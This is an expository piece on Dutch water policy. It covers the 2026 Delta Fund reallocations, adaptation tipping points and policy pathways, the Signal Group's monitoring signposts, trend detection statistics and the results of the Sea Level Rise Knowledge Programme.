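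Finally, the ring-fence does not protect one purpose within the fund from another. In the spring of 2026 the ministry took 82 million euros from the investment room to meet the European rules on water quality. It took another 104.8 million for maintenance in 2027, mostly because prices had risen steeply. Of that sum, 22.1 million was for the weir at Borgharen, on the Meuse, which a ship had hit. A further 11.3 million was for an overflow dam designed for a drop in water level of half a metre, although the drop can reach two and a half metres. The ministry could not sensibly refuse to pay for such repairs, but each one reduces the reserve for new work.

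### The letter of 16 October 2026

The ministry had already warned that more was coming. In a letter earlier in 2026, it called the full maintenance task neither feasible nor affordable within the funds' term (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Postponing maintenance would make it more expensive and cause more disruption. The ministry wanted to settle its priorities before the summer, in time for the 2027 budget. On 19 June it wrote to the House again about how it would weigh the options (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Afweegproces prioritering en perspectief*, 2026).

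On 16 October, a month after budget day, the minister, Vincent Karremans of the VVD, and his state secretary, Annet Bertram, sent the House their choices in *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (2026). Members who had compared the new Delta Programme with the fund's budget in September now had to repeat the comparison. Karremans and Bertram wrote that the country built hundreds of bridges, tunnels, sluices and flood defences in the decades after the Second World War, and argued that their steel and concrete now inevitably need renewal.

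The ministers paused a series of construction projects to free money for this. In water management, the Programmatic Approach to Large Waters, which restores nature in the big lakes, rivers and estuaries, loses its funding from 2033. The ministers are also moving 567 million euros to the repair and maintenance of concrete structures, which is more than the Delta Fund's entire maintenance budget for 2026. The Tweede Kamer's list of annexes to the ministers' letter includes a ranking of Mobility Fund projects, but no ranking of Delta Fund projects.

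Kostić, a member of the House, asked how this fitted with the legal duties under the European Water Framework Directive and the Nature Restoration Regulation. The question mattered because such duties can protect spending better than the fund does. The ministry had told the Tweede Kamer (2026) that it had limited room to shift budgets, since much of the money was already committed under contracts or needed for work the law required. Karremans (2026) began his reply of 28 October, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*, by saying it had been clear for years that upkeep required considerably more money.

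That same day the House debated the ministry's budget. De Hoop, of the party PRO, asked why the minister had secured no more than 1.5 billion euros in one-off money despite all the distress calls, and whether compensation for inflation was properly arranged for the coming years (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Schriftelijke antwoorden op vragen gesteld tijdens de eerste termijn van de begrotingsbehandeling*, 2026). The cabinet had announced a larger amount in September, an extra 5.1 billion euros up to 2040, but that was for the Mobility Fund (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet wil 5,1 miljard extra besteden aan infrastructuur*, 2026).

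When Karremans announced the pauses, he insisted that the plans would resume later. In a debate on 24 November, Pieter Grinwis of the ChristenUnie asked whether there would be room for the stopped projects once new money became available in a few years. Karremans did not confirm that there would. He spoke of further measures to pay for maintenance and told the House that such shifts, at the expense of new construction, would be necessary more often. "All those beautiful waterworks", he said, were not getting any younger. Dagblad010's *Karremans* (2026), which carried the news agency ANP's account of the debate, adds that he expects a study next summer on how to balance money, staff and plans.

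The case for what Karremans did is strong. Maintenance is one of the purposes in the Delta Act, so moving money to it respects the ring-fence as long as the money is spent on sluices and flood defences, not motorway viaducts. A sluice that fails next winter endangers people alive now. Letting existing defences decay while planning new ones would be a worse mistake than moving the money, and repairs get more expensive with every year of delay.

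Supporters of the fund should worry that when money runs short, a minister can most easily take it from work that has no contract yet and from years that are far off. The spring budget classed 70% of the 2026 spending on flood protection investment as legally committed, which covers projects under construction. The other 30%, for projects still in the study and planning phases, has only administrative agreements behind it. The nature programme loses its money from 2033, seven years away and well beyond the present parliament's term. Within the fund, distant needs can also lose money to near ones, and this has no obvious end because old structures will always need repairs.

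### Two percent of GDP

In September 2026, between the ministry's June letter and its October choices, Delta Commissioner Verdaas called for spending on water to rise from about 1% of gross domestic product to at least 2%. The summer had been dry, the Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years and the government had declared a water shortage, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Verdaas also warned that technical solutions would not be enough. Farmers in areas where salt water is spreading may have to grow different crops, households should expect flooded cellars more often, and hospitals and power installations will need extra protection from cloudbursts.

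The call covered far more spending than the Delta Fund's. Going by the CBS figures, Dutch GDP was about 990 billion euros in 2022, so the fund's 1.9 billion is less than 0.2% of it. The 1% must therefore include much that the minister does not control, such as spending by water boards and municipalities. Doubling the 1% would take about 10 billion euros more a year, five times the present fund, and much of that would presumably have to come from local taxes.

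A share of GDP is a crude way to decide how much to spend on dikes, because it is not based on a list of works and a country does not need twice the flood protection just because its economy has doubled. As a political demand, its advantage over the fund's present arrangement is that it concerns the level of spending. If a cabinet withheld inflation compensation, spending would visibly fall as a share of GDP, while the fund's fourteen-year table would barely change.

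The cabinet does not have to adopt the target, and within six weeks of the call its ministers were moving money between purposes. The Delta Act ensures that money in the fund is spent on water and that a delayed project does not normally lose its budget at the end of the year. These protections would be valuable to a ministry with an ordinary four-year budget. But the parliamentary majority still decides the size of the fund each year, and the minister chooses whether to spend it on a new dike, an old sluice or a restored estuary, subject to parliament's vote.

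## Adaptation tipping points and pathways

A minister choosing between an old sluice and a new dike needs to know how long the existing works will be good enough. Climate researchers usually started instead from a scenario and worked forward to its effects on rivers, coasts and farms. Each scenario gave a different set of effects.

*Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change* (Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2010) starts with existing Dutch water policies and examines how much change each could withstand. It defines an adaptation tipping point as the amount of change at which a current policy no longer meets its objective. The Delta Programme later built its planning method on this idea.

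### From objective to date

An analyst begins with the objective, which must be precise enough to tell whether a policy meets it. Dikes along the Rhine branches, for example, had to hold back a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,250. The analyst then looks for the condition, such as a certain sea level or river flow, at which the present policy no longer meets the objective. Neither step requires a forecast. The analyst uses climate scenarios only at the end, to estimate when that condition will arrive.

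Identifying the threshold before estimating when it will be reached helps when people disagree about the climate, as they did over the Deltacommissie's high estimates of sea level rise. Someone who expects the sea to rise half as fast can accept the same threshold and expect the sea to reach it later. When new scenarios come out, the analyst has to revise the date but can keep the engineering work behind the threshold.

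The result is a range of years, because sea level projections give different dates for the same rise. *Adaptation Turning Points*, a briefing from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), gives the example of safety standards that fail once the sea has risen 0.2 metres above its 1990 level. Kwadijk and colleagues found that policymakers could use uncertainty when it was expressed as the number of years their policy would last.

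The term "tipping point" can mislead because most people associate it with a major change in nature. PIK prefers "turning point", since a policy can reach its limit without any disaster. A dike that has fallen slightly below a standard of 1 in 1,250 would still hold almost every year, but it would no longer provide the protection the authorities had promised.

How much protection to promise is a political choice, so engineers cannot find a tipping point by measurement alone. The definition Dutch experts used in 2008 covered missed safety standards, as well as cases in which people judge a policy unaffordable or in which continuing it would require works that society won't accept.

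### What the Dutch cases showed

The Deltacommissie had asked where the tipping points in Dutch water policy were. Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency, and Deltares, a research institute for water and soil, replied in *Beantwoording kennisvragen Deltacommissie* (2008). A month later, Jeuken, Kwadijk and van Waveren published the interim results of the larger project on the main national waters in *De klimaatbestendigheid van Nederland Waterland* (2008). All three also co-wrote the 2010 paper.

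The freshwater supply in the south-west reaches its limit early, possibly around 2050. Salt water enters through the New Waterway, the open shipping channel to Rotterdam, and pushes further inland as the sea rises and the rivers carry less water in summer. In dry summers, water managers already use most of the available fresh water to push back the salt. As the rivers get saltier, they will more often be unable to supply users such as the greenhouses in the Westland and the tree nurseries in Boskoop. Kwadijk and colleagues concluded that climate change was more likely to threaten the freshwater supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there, a surprising result for a country that had organised its water policy around the flood of 1953.

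The IJsselmeer drains into the Wadden Sea at low tide without pumps. According to Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares, draining it this way through larger sluices remains the most cost-effective method until the sea has risen by about half a metre. After that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea, install large pumps or open the lake to the sea again. The experts considered pumping the least flexible choice, because once the country relied on pumps, it would have to keep them running indefinitely.

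Around Rotterdam, the existing strategy combines the Maeslant barrier, a storm surge barrier that can close the New Waterway, with works that give the rivers more room. The experts expected this strategy to fall short in 2100 or later. A storm surge barrier cannot protect the city for centuries. The alternatives are to build very wide dikes throughout the area or a sea lock that permanently closes the channel and leaves the port on the seaward side.

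Researchers found no tipping point for the sandy coast before 2200. The government protects this coast by adding sand, and can add more each year if the sea rises faster. It could also keep strengthening dikes for centuries.

Two other cases show that when a policy fails depends on more than the climate. On the upper Rhine branches, planned works would let the Netherlands handle 18,000 cubic metres of water per second, and no more than 17,500 could arrive in 2100 because the river in Germany cannot carry more. If German authorities raised their dikes on a large scale, that margin could disappear. Nature policy had already passed its tipping point for some waters. It aimed to preserve the species found in about 1900, when the Rhine at the German border averaged 11 degrees Celsius. By 2100 the river will probably average 16 to 18 degrees, which suits a different set of species.

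Dikes and sluices cannot cool the Rhine by five degrees, so it may be best to change the objective. PIK calls this an often overlooked way to adapt. It is sometimes reasonable, but it also lets a government avoid any tipping point by lowering its standards. Setting objectives in law makes this harder, because parliament has to vote to change them.

### The latest date for a decision

Knowing when a policy will fail is not enough, because its replacement takes time to study, approve and build. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, reason backwards from the tipping point to find the last moment for a decision:

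latest decision date = date of the tipping point − lead time

The lead time is the time from deciding on a measure to having it work. Take an illustrative example in which a policy fails after a further 50 centimetres of sea level rise, and its replacement has a lead time of 25 years. The decision date then depends on how fast the sea rises:

| Sea level rise per year | Threshold reached in | Decision due in | Further rise by that date |
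|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 125 years | 100 years | 40 cm |
| 10 mm | 50 years | 25 years | 25 cm |
| 20 mm | 25 years | now | 0 cm |

If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year instead of 4, the time left to decide falls by three-quarters. The lead time stays the same, so it takes up half of the available period instead of a fifth.

The last column matters for monitoring because the people watching the sea have to track how fast it is rising as well as its height. The sea level at which a decision is due equals the threshold minus the rate of rise times the lead time. A government that planned to act once the sea had risen by 40 centimetres would be on time at the slow rate, but 15 years late at 10 millimetres a year. Deltares took both the rate and the height into account when it reviewed the Delta Programme's strategies for accelerated sea level rise, according to the programme's *What is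 the situation regarding the rising sea level*.

Acceleration makes the date harder to judge. If the sea now rises by 4 millimetres a year and this rate increases by 0.1 millimetres every year, the sea would reach the threshold in about 68 years and the decision would be due in about 43. Someone who projected today's rate forward would think the decision was 100 years away.

Lead times can also be much longer than 25 years. The Delta Works took 44 years from the appointment of the first Delta Committee to the end of construction. With that lead time and a rise of 10 millimetres a year, the decision in the example would be due in six years.

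Haasnoot and colleagues add that the lead time depends on existing structures. The decision has to come sooner if builders must first remove an earlier structure, but a measure that can build on the old one can wait almost until the tipping point. A government may also deliberately decide late if it accepts missing its objective until the new works are ready. For frontier AI, the latest decision date is likewise the date of the tipping point minus the lead time for safeguards.

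### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

Planners also need to know what could replace a policy, and which choices today would rule out good choices later. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined two existing methods for this. Adaptation pathways show which measures can follow once an earlier one reaches its tipping point. Adaptive policymaking adds signposts, which are indicators to watch, and triggers, the values of those indicators at which a decision or action is due. The combined method has eight steps:

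1. Describe the area and its main uncertainties, and define success in measurable targets.
2. Compare the present and a range of possible futures with those targets, assuming no new policy, and look for gaps.
3. Collect a wide range of possible actions.
4. Estimate each action's "sell-by date", the time at which it stops meeting the targets in each scenario, and drop the ineffective ones.
5. Combine the remaining actions into pathways.
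6. Choose a small number of preferred pathways, usually two to four, that suit people with different views and values.
7. Add preparations and corrections, with the signposts and triggers that go with them.
8. Write the plan, including what to do now, what to prepare so that later options stay open, and what can wait.

Planners can draw the outcome of step five like a metro map. Each action is a line, its tipping point is a terminus, and transfer stations show where planners can switch to another action. In a hypothetical example from the paper, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would work for the rest of the century, but B would last only about five more years. C would last the century in every scenario except one. A scorecard beside the map compares the pathways' costs and side effects.

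The dates on the map only have to be roughly right, for example "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

The team tested the method on the IJsselmeer. They defined success as a hundred years with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages about once in ten years, as at present. They used scenarios in which the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the Dutch population was between 12 and 24 million. They found that the existing plan would meet these criteria for roughly 30 years, and that improvements to the current system would add about ten more.

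Decisions about floods and fresh water depended on each other, which separate plans for floods and drought could easily have missed. The government could keep the lake at its present level by pumping the excess into the sea, but then it could not raise the lake to store extra water. Letting the lake rise with the sea would mean raising the dikes around it, but would provide a reserve for dry summers.

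The test shows how to use the method, but it is weak evidence that the method produces better decisions. The team assumed that climate and society would change at a steady rate, relied partly on expert judgement and called the case illustrative. They also cited an older warning that even years of monitoring cannot prove a planning method right unless a competing plan runs alongside it, which the Netherlands cannot do with a national programme.

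### How the Delta Programme adopted the method

Wim Kuijken, the first Delta Commissioner, had a similar idea in 2010. In a passage that Haasnoot and colleagues quote, he described "adaptive delta planning" as a way to keep options open and avoid lock-in, where earlier choices make it too hard to change course. The Delta Programme introduced the approach in 2011 as "adaptive delta management". Shortly before Haasnoot defended her thesis, the Delta Programme's *TomTom for water management in the future* (2013) compared her maps to a car's navigation system.

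The Delta Programme describes adaptive delta management as connecting present decisions with long-term tasks, choosing flexible solutions and having several strategies ready so that the authorities can switch quickly. It also means combining water projects with other investments, such as nature or housing.

A long-term plan helps when replacing old waterworks, for example. Rijkswaterstaat has estimated which locks, dams and barriers will need replacement over the next 50 to 100 years, and when. Without the long-term plan, it might replace a worn-out lock and find ten years later that higher water means the same spot needs a pump. The authorities can also build in stages. In the centre of the country, they have been increasing the capacity of an emergency freshwater route from about 7 to about 15 cubic metres a second through ten smaller projects.

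The programme sent to parliament in September 2014 contained 14 pathways up to 2100 (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017, *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*). The map for Rotterdam divides measures into three periods, 2015 to 2030, 2030 to 2050 and 2050 to 2100. It also includes preparations, such as reserving land to widen rivers and studying whether to divide the Rhine's water differently among its branches. If the government changed that division, engineers would have to design dike projects for the new flows.

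Dutch regions usually follow several pathways at once, unlike a traveller on the metro map, who in theory is on one line at a time. They strengthen dikes, build river bypasses and try out ways to limit damage if a dike fails. This gives them other options if one measure fails, but makes it harder to work out how one measure affects another.

Much of the work did not depend on these pathways. The dikes that had failed the 2006 audit needed work regardless of how much the sea rose. By a rough estimate in the same paper, climate change and sinking land accounted for about 40% of the reasons to invest in better flood protection, and overdue maintenance and outdated standards accounted for the other 60%.

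Still, tipping points became central to how commissioners explained their job. Peter Glas said in January 2021 that "Proactive flood defence is all about finding the tipping points" (Dutch Water Sector, *CAS2021 uncertain rate of sea level rise calls for adaptive climate adaptation*, 2021).

### What the people who used it reported

Bloemen and colleagues compared the Dutch programme with Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal flooding. The London plan covers rises in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres by 2100. It provides for a possible new barrier in 2070 if levels rise by 90 centimetres over the century, and that date can move if monitoring shows a faster or slower rise.

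Both teams found that pathways kept decisions from stalling. Politicians could agree on the next step and leave later ones open, even when they disagreed about the climate of 2100. In a 2014 online survey, people who had worked on the Dutch strategies gave the method 4.6 out of 5 for bringing long-term objectives into short-term decisions, and 4.2 for raising awareness of uncertainty. Of 645 respondents to a survey at the programme's 2013 congress, 72% agreed that the programme successfully connected short-term decisions with long-term objectives. Only 47% were positive about the pathways themselves, and 15% felt unable to judge them.

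These are the opinions of people inside the Dutch water sector. Bloemen worked on the Delta Commissioner's staff, which also commissioned the online survey. The researchers discussed their findings at outside conferences to reduce bias, and they were frank about the problems. But the surveys measured whether people found the method helpful, and could not show whether it led them to build the right works at the right time. An official evaluation in 2016 concluded that it was too early to judge the method's value for carrying out the plans.

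### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate when a policy will miss an unclear target. Users in the online survey ranked finding tipping points among the hardest parts of the method. For fresh water, where the 2010 study had found the more likely threat, the Delta Programme had to suspend the search for tipping points by 2017 because its goals were too imprecise to give even an approximate date.

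One response is to make the goals precise. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (De Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021) recommends clear objectives, preferably with measurable indicators. A precise goal for fresh water would state how often farmers in each region may have to go without it, and some farmers would object. The method can't resolve that conflict, but it shows the government which decision it has been avoiding. Planners don't need a tipping point where a policy is easy to adjust every year, as with adding sand to the coast.

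People disagree about what the country should protect, and critics of adaptation planning argue that its methods leave out the influence of powerful interests. Planners can partly address this by testing the options against different sets of values. In 2008 Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares compared the choices of three imaginary planners, who respectively favoured control, markets and the environment. They differed on much, but all three needed a large freshwater reserve and wanted to set land aside immediately. A government can start with measures like these before it settles the larger dispute, but it will eventually have to settle that too, and a group that expects to lose has good reason to delay.

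The flow of the Rhine varies so much from year to year that, even with rapid climate change, it could take three or four decades to detect a trend in its peaks. In the example with the sea rising by 10 millimetres a year, the decision was due in 25 years. On the same schedule, a decision about a river project would be due before a trend could be detected. Bloemen and colleagues suggest combining measurements with models, and watching indicators that may change sooner, such as the Rhine's summer flow. The choice of indicators is largely up to the Signal Group. Decision makers can also act on weaker evidence when they don't have time to wait for proof.

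Pathways tend to begin with small measures, such as higher dikes, and leave drastic ones, such as a new dam across an estuary, for the distant future. Every investment in the present system makes it more expensive to abandon. This lock-in could lead a minister in 2060 to keep raising dikes because her predecessors spent so much on them, even though a dam would be better by then. Bloemen and colleagues propose calculating costs and benefits over the whole pathway, including the cost of switching. They also propose writing off investments over shorter periods or choosing measures designed for a short life. These proposals would help with the accounting, but the researchers admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to make a planned switch to drastic measures. Governments often take such measures only after a disaster, as the Dutch did after the 1953 flood.

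Reserving land for a future river channel keeps an option open, but the land cannot be used for houses, and its owners and the municipality bear part of the cost. Whether the reservation is worthwhile depends on how likely the government is to need the land. Suppose the reservation costs 10 million euros and building the channel later without it would cost an extra 200 million. Ignoring interest, the reservation is worthwhile if the chance of needing the channel is more than 5%. That chance is hard to estimate, and the Dutch teams often found real options analysis, the formal technique for valuing flexibility, too complicated to use.

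Waiting also makes it harder for other people to plan. A farmer who doesn't know whether the government will supply more fresh water to his region may hesitate to expand. Bloemen and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since a larger farm would need even more water. But if the government ruled out the extra supply, farmers and companies would have a stronger reason to invest in salt-resistant crops or water purification. Keeping an option open is therefore not always better than closing it, and planners should consider what others will do in the meantime.

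The method may be too difficult for the organisations that have to use it. Bloemen and colleagues cite a study of England, where planners had to allow for a flat 20% increase in peak river flows. Experts regarded the figure as a makeshift estimate at best, but it changed the plans. The approach to sea level rise was more sophisticated, with guidance that followed the latest science, but it worked less well and made organisations anxious about whether and how to adapt.

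De Jong and colleagues found a similar gap in the Netherlands through 14 interviews and a study of policy documents. The maps in use showed only the preferred strategy, without alternatives, signposts or transfer stations. This is hard to reconcile with the Delta Programme's description of having several strategies ready. Water boards and municipalities hardly ever used scenarios or pathways, and mostly planned for an average rise in sea level. The method therefore gave officials less help than it should have in deciding when to change strategy and which one to adopt.

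The three researchers recommended training, regional scenarios that show local authorities how a higher sea would affect them, and proper pathways for the main long-term coastal strategies. They did not conclude that the Netherlands should give up the method. In theory, planners reassess a strategy whenever new information arrives. The Delta Programme does so on a fixed schedule, which the researchers expected to help in practice because it gives busy organisations a date to work towards.

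The government has since taken up pathway maps again, beyond water management. In *Verkenning van adaptatiepaden voor de Nationale Klimaatadaptatiestrategie 2026*, Kolen, Lugt and colleagues, including Haasnoot, developed methods for using the maps in the new national climate adaptation strategy. In the foreword to that strategy, the Rijksoverheid, the Dutch national government, explains that the maps show which measures work best at different speeds of climate change. The government also wants provinces, municipalities, water boards and companies to adapt, and they will have to work with the maps.

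## The Signal Group and the six-yearly review

An adaptation pathway only helps if someone notices in time that the next measure is due. Since 2017 the Delta Programme's expert Signal Group has had this job, backed up by the six-yearly review. Neither can start a measure. Their findings lead to more research and to advice that the minister need not follow, whereas the legal dike standards can force an authority to act.

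### Who watches, and what they watch

The Signal Group started with ten experts. According to the Delta Programme, they come from six institutions: the meteorological institute KNMI, the environmental assessment agency PBL, the statistics office CBS, the research institute Deltares, Wageningen University & Research, and the branch of Rijkswaterstaat that deals with water, traffic and the environment. Most of these are government bodies, and Rijkswaterstaat is an agency of the infrastructure ministry, so the group is not an outside watchdog. But its members' institutions collect much of the data themselves, so they don't have to request it from others.

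A separate group checks whether the authorities are carrying out the plans and whether the measures work. The Signal Group looks at what is changing around the plans, using eight indicators. These are probably the eight developments for which Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, listed signposts:

| Development | Main signposts |
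|---|---|
| Sea level rise | Projected rise along the Dutch coast by 2050, 2100 and 2200; sand added to the coast each year; how often storm surge barriers close; winter days when the IJsselmeer cannot drain |
| Rhine and Meuse | Projected extreme high and low flows |
| Land use and population | Projected land use, economic value and population in 2050 |
| Drought | Largest shortfall of rain in the year |
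| Salt in fresh water | How often, and for how long, freshwater intakes have to stop |
| Flooding from rain | Frequency and intensity of extreme rainfall |
| Heat | Days above 30°C and nights above 20°C |
| Knowledge and innovation | New findings on damage, costs, measures and the strength of flood defences |

Several of the signposts are projections, so a new climate model can produce a signal before sea-level rise has accelerated. This gives planners more time, but sceptics can dispute the projection. Other signposts help the experts interpret the main ones. For drought, these include the number of sprinkler installations, because a farmer who buys one presumably expects more dry summers.

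The group reports every year. Its findings, and what they could mean for the regional strategies, go into the yearly Delta Programme, which members of parliament receive on budget day along with the commissioner's advice. The experts also discuss the findings and their possible implications with representatives of the regions and themes.

In its first assessment, the group judged the strength of a signal by whether models projected the change, whether observations supported the models, and whether there was a plausible explanation. It did not set a critical value for each signpost, and it counted a trend or a change in frequency as a signal. The programme therefore had signposts but hardly any triggers in the strict sense, since nobody had specified a sea level or river flow at which a decision was due.

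### What makes a good signpost

In Haasnoot and colleagues' method, an analyst first lists the plan's key decisions and the assumptions it depends on, then asks which developments could make a decision necessary or an assumption false. The analyst chooses what to measure only after these steps, then tests whether it would give a signal in time and combines the best signposts into a set.

A good signpost must be measurable and show a change early enough to prepare and build the next measure. It should rarely raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Decision makers must find it convincing, and it should connect to how an authority actually makes decisions. Monitoring it should be affordable.

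These requirements often conflict. Some signposts measure an outside cause, such as the global sea level, while others measure how well the country is doing, such as the damage from floods. Flood damage would convince a minister immediately, but it also depends on where people build and on whether a severe storm hits that year. The global sea level gives a clearer and earlier signal but is little help in judging any particular dike. The team recommends using both kinds, and using proxies where the events of real concern are too rare to track. For instance, a change in a river's average flow may be a sign that its extremes are changing.

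Some intended users doubted that they needed the system, pointing out that the Delta Programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. Others had no interest in the technical details. The designers responded by separating the signposts users need to know from those that are nice to know, and by giving a reason for each choice. Van Alphen, one of the paper's three authors, worked on the Delta Commissioner's staff. The group had not yet put the full system to use when the paper appeared, so the paper explains the design well but can't show how the system performed.

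### Why a trend takes decades to show

The sea off the Dutch coast is higher in a stormy year than in a calm one, and the Rhine carries far more water in a wet summer than in a dry one. A trend only becomes visible once it has added up to more than this yearly variation. If the variation is random from year to year, a standard approximation gives the length of record needed to detect a steady trend:

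years needed ≈ (6.9 × typical yearly variation ÷ yearly trend)^(2/3)

At this length, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect the trend in about half of all possible records. If the yearly average sea level typically varies by 50 millimetres around a trend of 4 millimetres a year, detecting the trend would take about 20 years. The highest water level of each year varies much more because it depends on a single storm. If it varied by 200 millimetres around the same trend, detection would take about 49 years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why hydrologists prefer to look for trends in averages rather than in the extremes that break dikes.

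Haasnoot and colleagues reported simulations for three Dutch signposts, using many artificial weather series and a scenario with 4 degrees of warming by 2100. In half the series, a trend in the yearly shortfall of rain became detectable at the 5% level between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in the river's average summer flow would become detectable around 2035 to 2045, and a trend in sea level earlier, on average before 2035. With slower warming, the trends would be weaker and take longer to detect.

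Whether such dates are early enough depends on when the tipping point comes and how long the response takes to prepare and build. If the freshwater supply in the south-west reaches its limit around 2050, a signal from the summer flow in 2040 would leave about ten years, enough to build a larger inlet but not a project on the scale of the Delta Works.

An analyst can get an earlier signal by accepting weaker evidence. At the usual 5% level, a test will still show a change one time in twenty when nothing is changing. The 2018 paper suggests treating results below 5% as strong signals, those from 5 to 15% as moderate and those from 15 to 25% as weak. The government may build something too early or in the wrong place if it acts on a false alarm, but if it misses a signal, the country may lack protection when it needs it.

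Watching more signposts also increases the number of false alarms. If eight signposts were independent and none was really changing, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of tests would be about 34% at the 5% level and 90% at the 25% level. If a group reacted to every weak signal, people would soon stop listening to it. Several signposts that indicate the same change are better evidence, although analysts have to account for many of them responding to the same weather.

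The team would match the evidence required to the consequences of being wrong. A weak signal is enough to justify a study, a reservation of land or a cheap measure that is useful anyway. An expensive flood defence needs stronger evidence. But if it takes 20 to 30 years to build and the consequences of being late are severe, the government may have to act on a weak signal that models confirm, or decide without waiting for a signal.

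### A test on the Afsluitdijk

In 2019 researchers tested candidate signposts on a model of the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and the IJsselmeer. They considered a decision around 2050, after the dam's renovation. If the yearly chance of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000, the authorities would raise the dam. If it had fallen to 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of its outer core and use the space for nature and recreation.

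The first signpost, the average rate of sea level rise over ten years, detected a faster rise with very little error. But it barely responded to stronger storm surges, which could raise the dam's chance of failure to the same level. A government that monitored only sea level could therefore have missed the growing danger from storms.

The highest water level of each year at Den Oever, near the dam, worked better and could detect either danger. The researchers also calculated the cost of different trigger values, counting both unnecessary works and works that came too late. The total cost was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on whether the sea or the storms were changing.

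The same signpost could not reliably show that the dam had become safer than necessary. Every trigger value that avoided needless changes also missed many justified ones. Adding records from four neighbouring stations and averaging over 20 years improved the result, but a noticeable risk of error remained. The calculation treated the stations as independent, although a single storm surge is likely to raise the water at all five. A 20-year average also describes conditions about ten years ago, which uses up some of the time monitoring is supposed to save.

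The researchers concluded that if no trigger keeps both kinds of error low, planners need a better signpost, and if they can't find one, they should build something now that will withstand a wide range of futures. Planners can check whether such a trigger exists before adopting an adaptive plan. The researchers also questioned the usual emphasis on false alarms. A scientist who announces a change should have to prove it, but a government that waits for proof may lose as much by doing nothing as it would by building too early.

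### When the signpost is political

The strategies depend partly on political assumptions, such as whether Dutch voters will still want an open channel to Rotterdam's port in 2080 and whether farmers will accept saltier water. KNMI can tell whether the sea is rising faster, but it can't answer these questions. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, tried out a monitoring approach on the Delta Programme and found that technical signposts need to be kept apart from political ones because they require different ways of learning and different people. Experts can assess a technical signpost by comparing measurements. When an assumption is political, the people who made it or have to live with it need to review it, because a group of ten scientists has no mandate to settle it.

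The researchers also warned that indicators chosen in advance can miss what happens during the work. They cited a water company that required central approval for replacements above a certain amount. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the limit. Supply became more reliable but costs rose, and anyone counting only the large orders would have thought the strategy was working.

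Analysts also need to keep the same indicators for a long time to find a slow trend, and staff who must keep adapting to new reporting requirements become tired and cynical. But when an indicator stays in place for decades, people may start reporting on it only to satisfy the system. Hermans and colleagues suggest concentrating on the assumptions that matter most and are least certain, including those of the other parties as well as the agency's own, though they do not claim that this removes the conflict.

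PBL had also designed a monitoring and evaluation framework for the programme, *Koers houden in de delta* ("Staying on course in the delta"), to support both learning and accountability. The government responded to the official evaluation of the Delta Act in the papers of the Tweede Kamer. It agreed that monitoring progress was an important task for the commissioner and shared the evaluators' concern that the programme might get stuck making and adjusting plans.

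Learning and accountability can conflict. The Dutch arrangement probably favours learning, since water boards can report a delay to the commissioner without risking a penalty. But a bad result may have no consequences for the authority responsible.

### From a warning to a research programme

The Signal Group's first findings, published with the Delta Programme 2018 in September 2017, included an early warning that the sea might rise faster and higher than the programme's scenarios assumed. The warning led to further research, and in 2019 the minister initiated a multi-year Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme, commissioned jointly with the Delta Commissioner. The warning did not change or speed up any works.

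The programme studied how long the country could keep its present approach to floods, the coast and fresh water as the sea rose by anything from half a metre to five metres. Like the tipping point method, it started from fixed sea levels instead of climate scenarios. This turned out to be a wise choice. When the minister, Vincent Karremans, announced the programme's completion on 19 June 2026, researchers were revising the emission scenarios, and he could tell parliament that the results still held. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026) gives these main thresholds:

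| Sea level rise | Consequence |
|---|---|
| From 0.4 m | IJmuiden can no longer drain by gravity and needs pumps |
| From 0.6 m | The present storm surge barriers close more often |
| From 0.8–1.0 m | The Afsluitdijk depends on pumps |
| 1 m | 60% of the main flood defences, over 2,100 km, must be higher and wider than in 2050 |
| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood protection is still technically possible |
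| Up to 5 m | Adding sand can still maintain the coast, but takes far more sand |

For flood protection this is fairly reassuring. The Deltacommissie's high estimate of sea level rise by 2100, 1.3 metres, is less than half of the 3 metres that the present approach could handle. But "technically possible" assumes enough space, sand, clay, money and people. Karremans added that every package of measures burdens some regions and sectors more than others, which makes dividing the burden the hard part.

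The findings on fresh water were worse. Until the sea has risen by half a metre, shortages come mainly from drought and low river flow. Beyond that, the sea pushes more salt into the rivers and groundwater, and holding it back takes much more river water, while the rivers supply less. Measures can limit the salt in some places but cannot keep it at today's level, so people will have to use the land differently. This agrees with what Kwadijk and colleagues concluded in 2010.

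The research affected policy before it ended. The government agreed to be careful with the sand reserves in the North Sea, which compete for space with other uses of the sea. In December 2024 the authorities agreed to update the strips of land they reserve for widening dikes. Three dike projects tried out designs that later generations can extend. These steps keep options open without committing the country to a new strategy.

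The ministry intends to include the next steps in the National Water Programme for 2028 to 2033, which is due at the end of 2027, just over ten years after the first warning. The delay probably did little harm to flood protection, since the research found that sea level rise alone will not require a change in the strategy with closable barriers this century. But nobody could have been sure of that in 2017. If the programme had found a tipping point in 2050 and a lead time of 30 years, the decision would have been due in 2020, a year after the research began.

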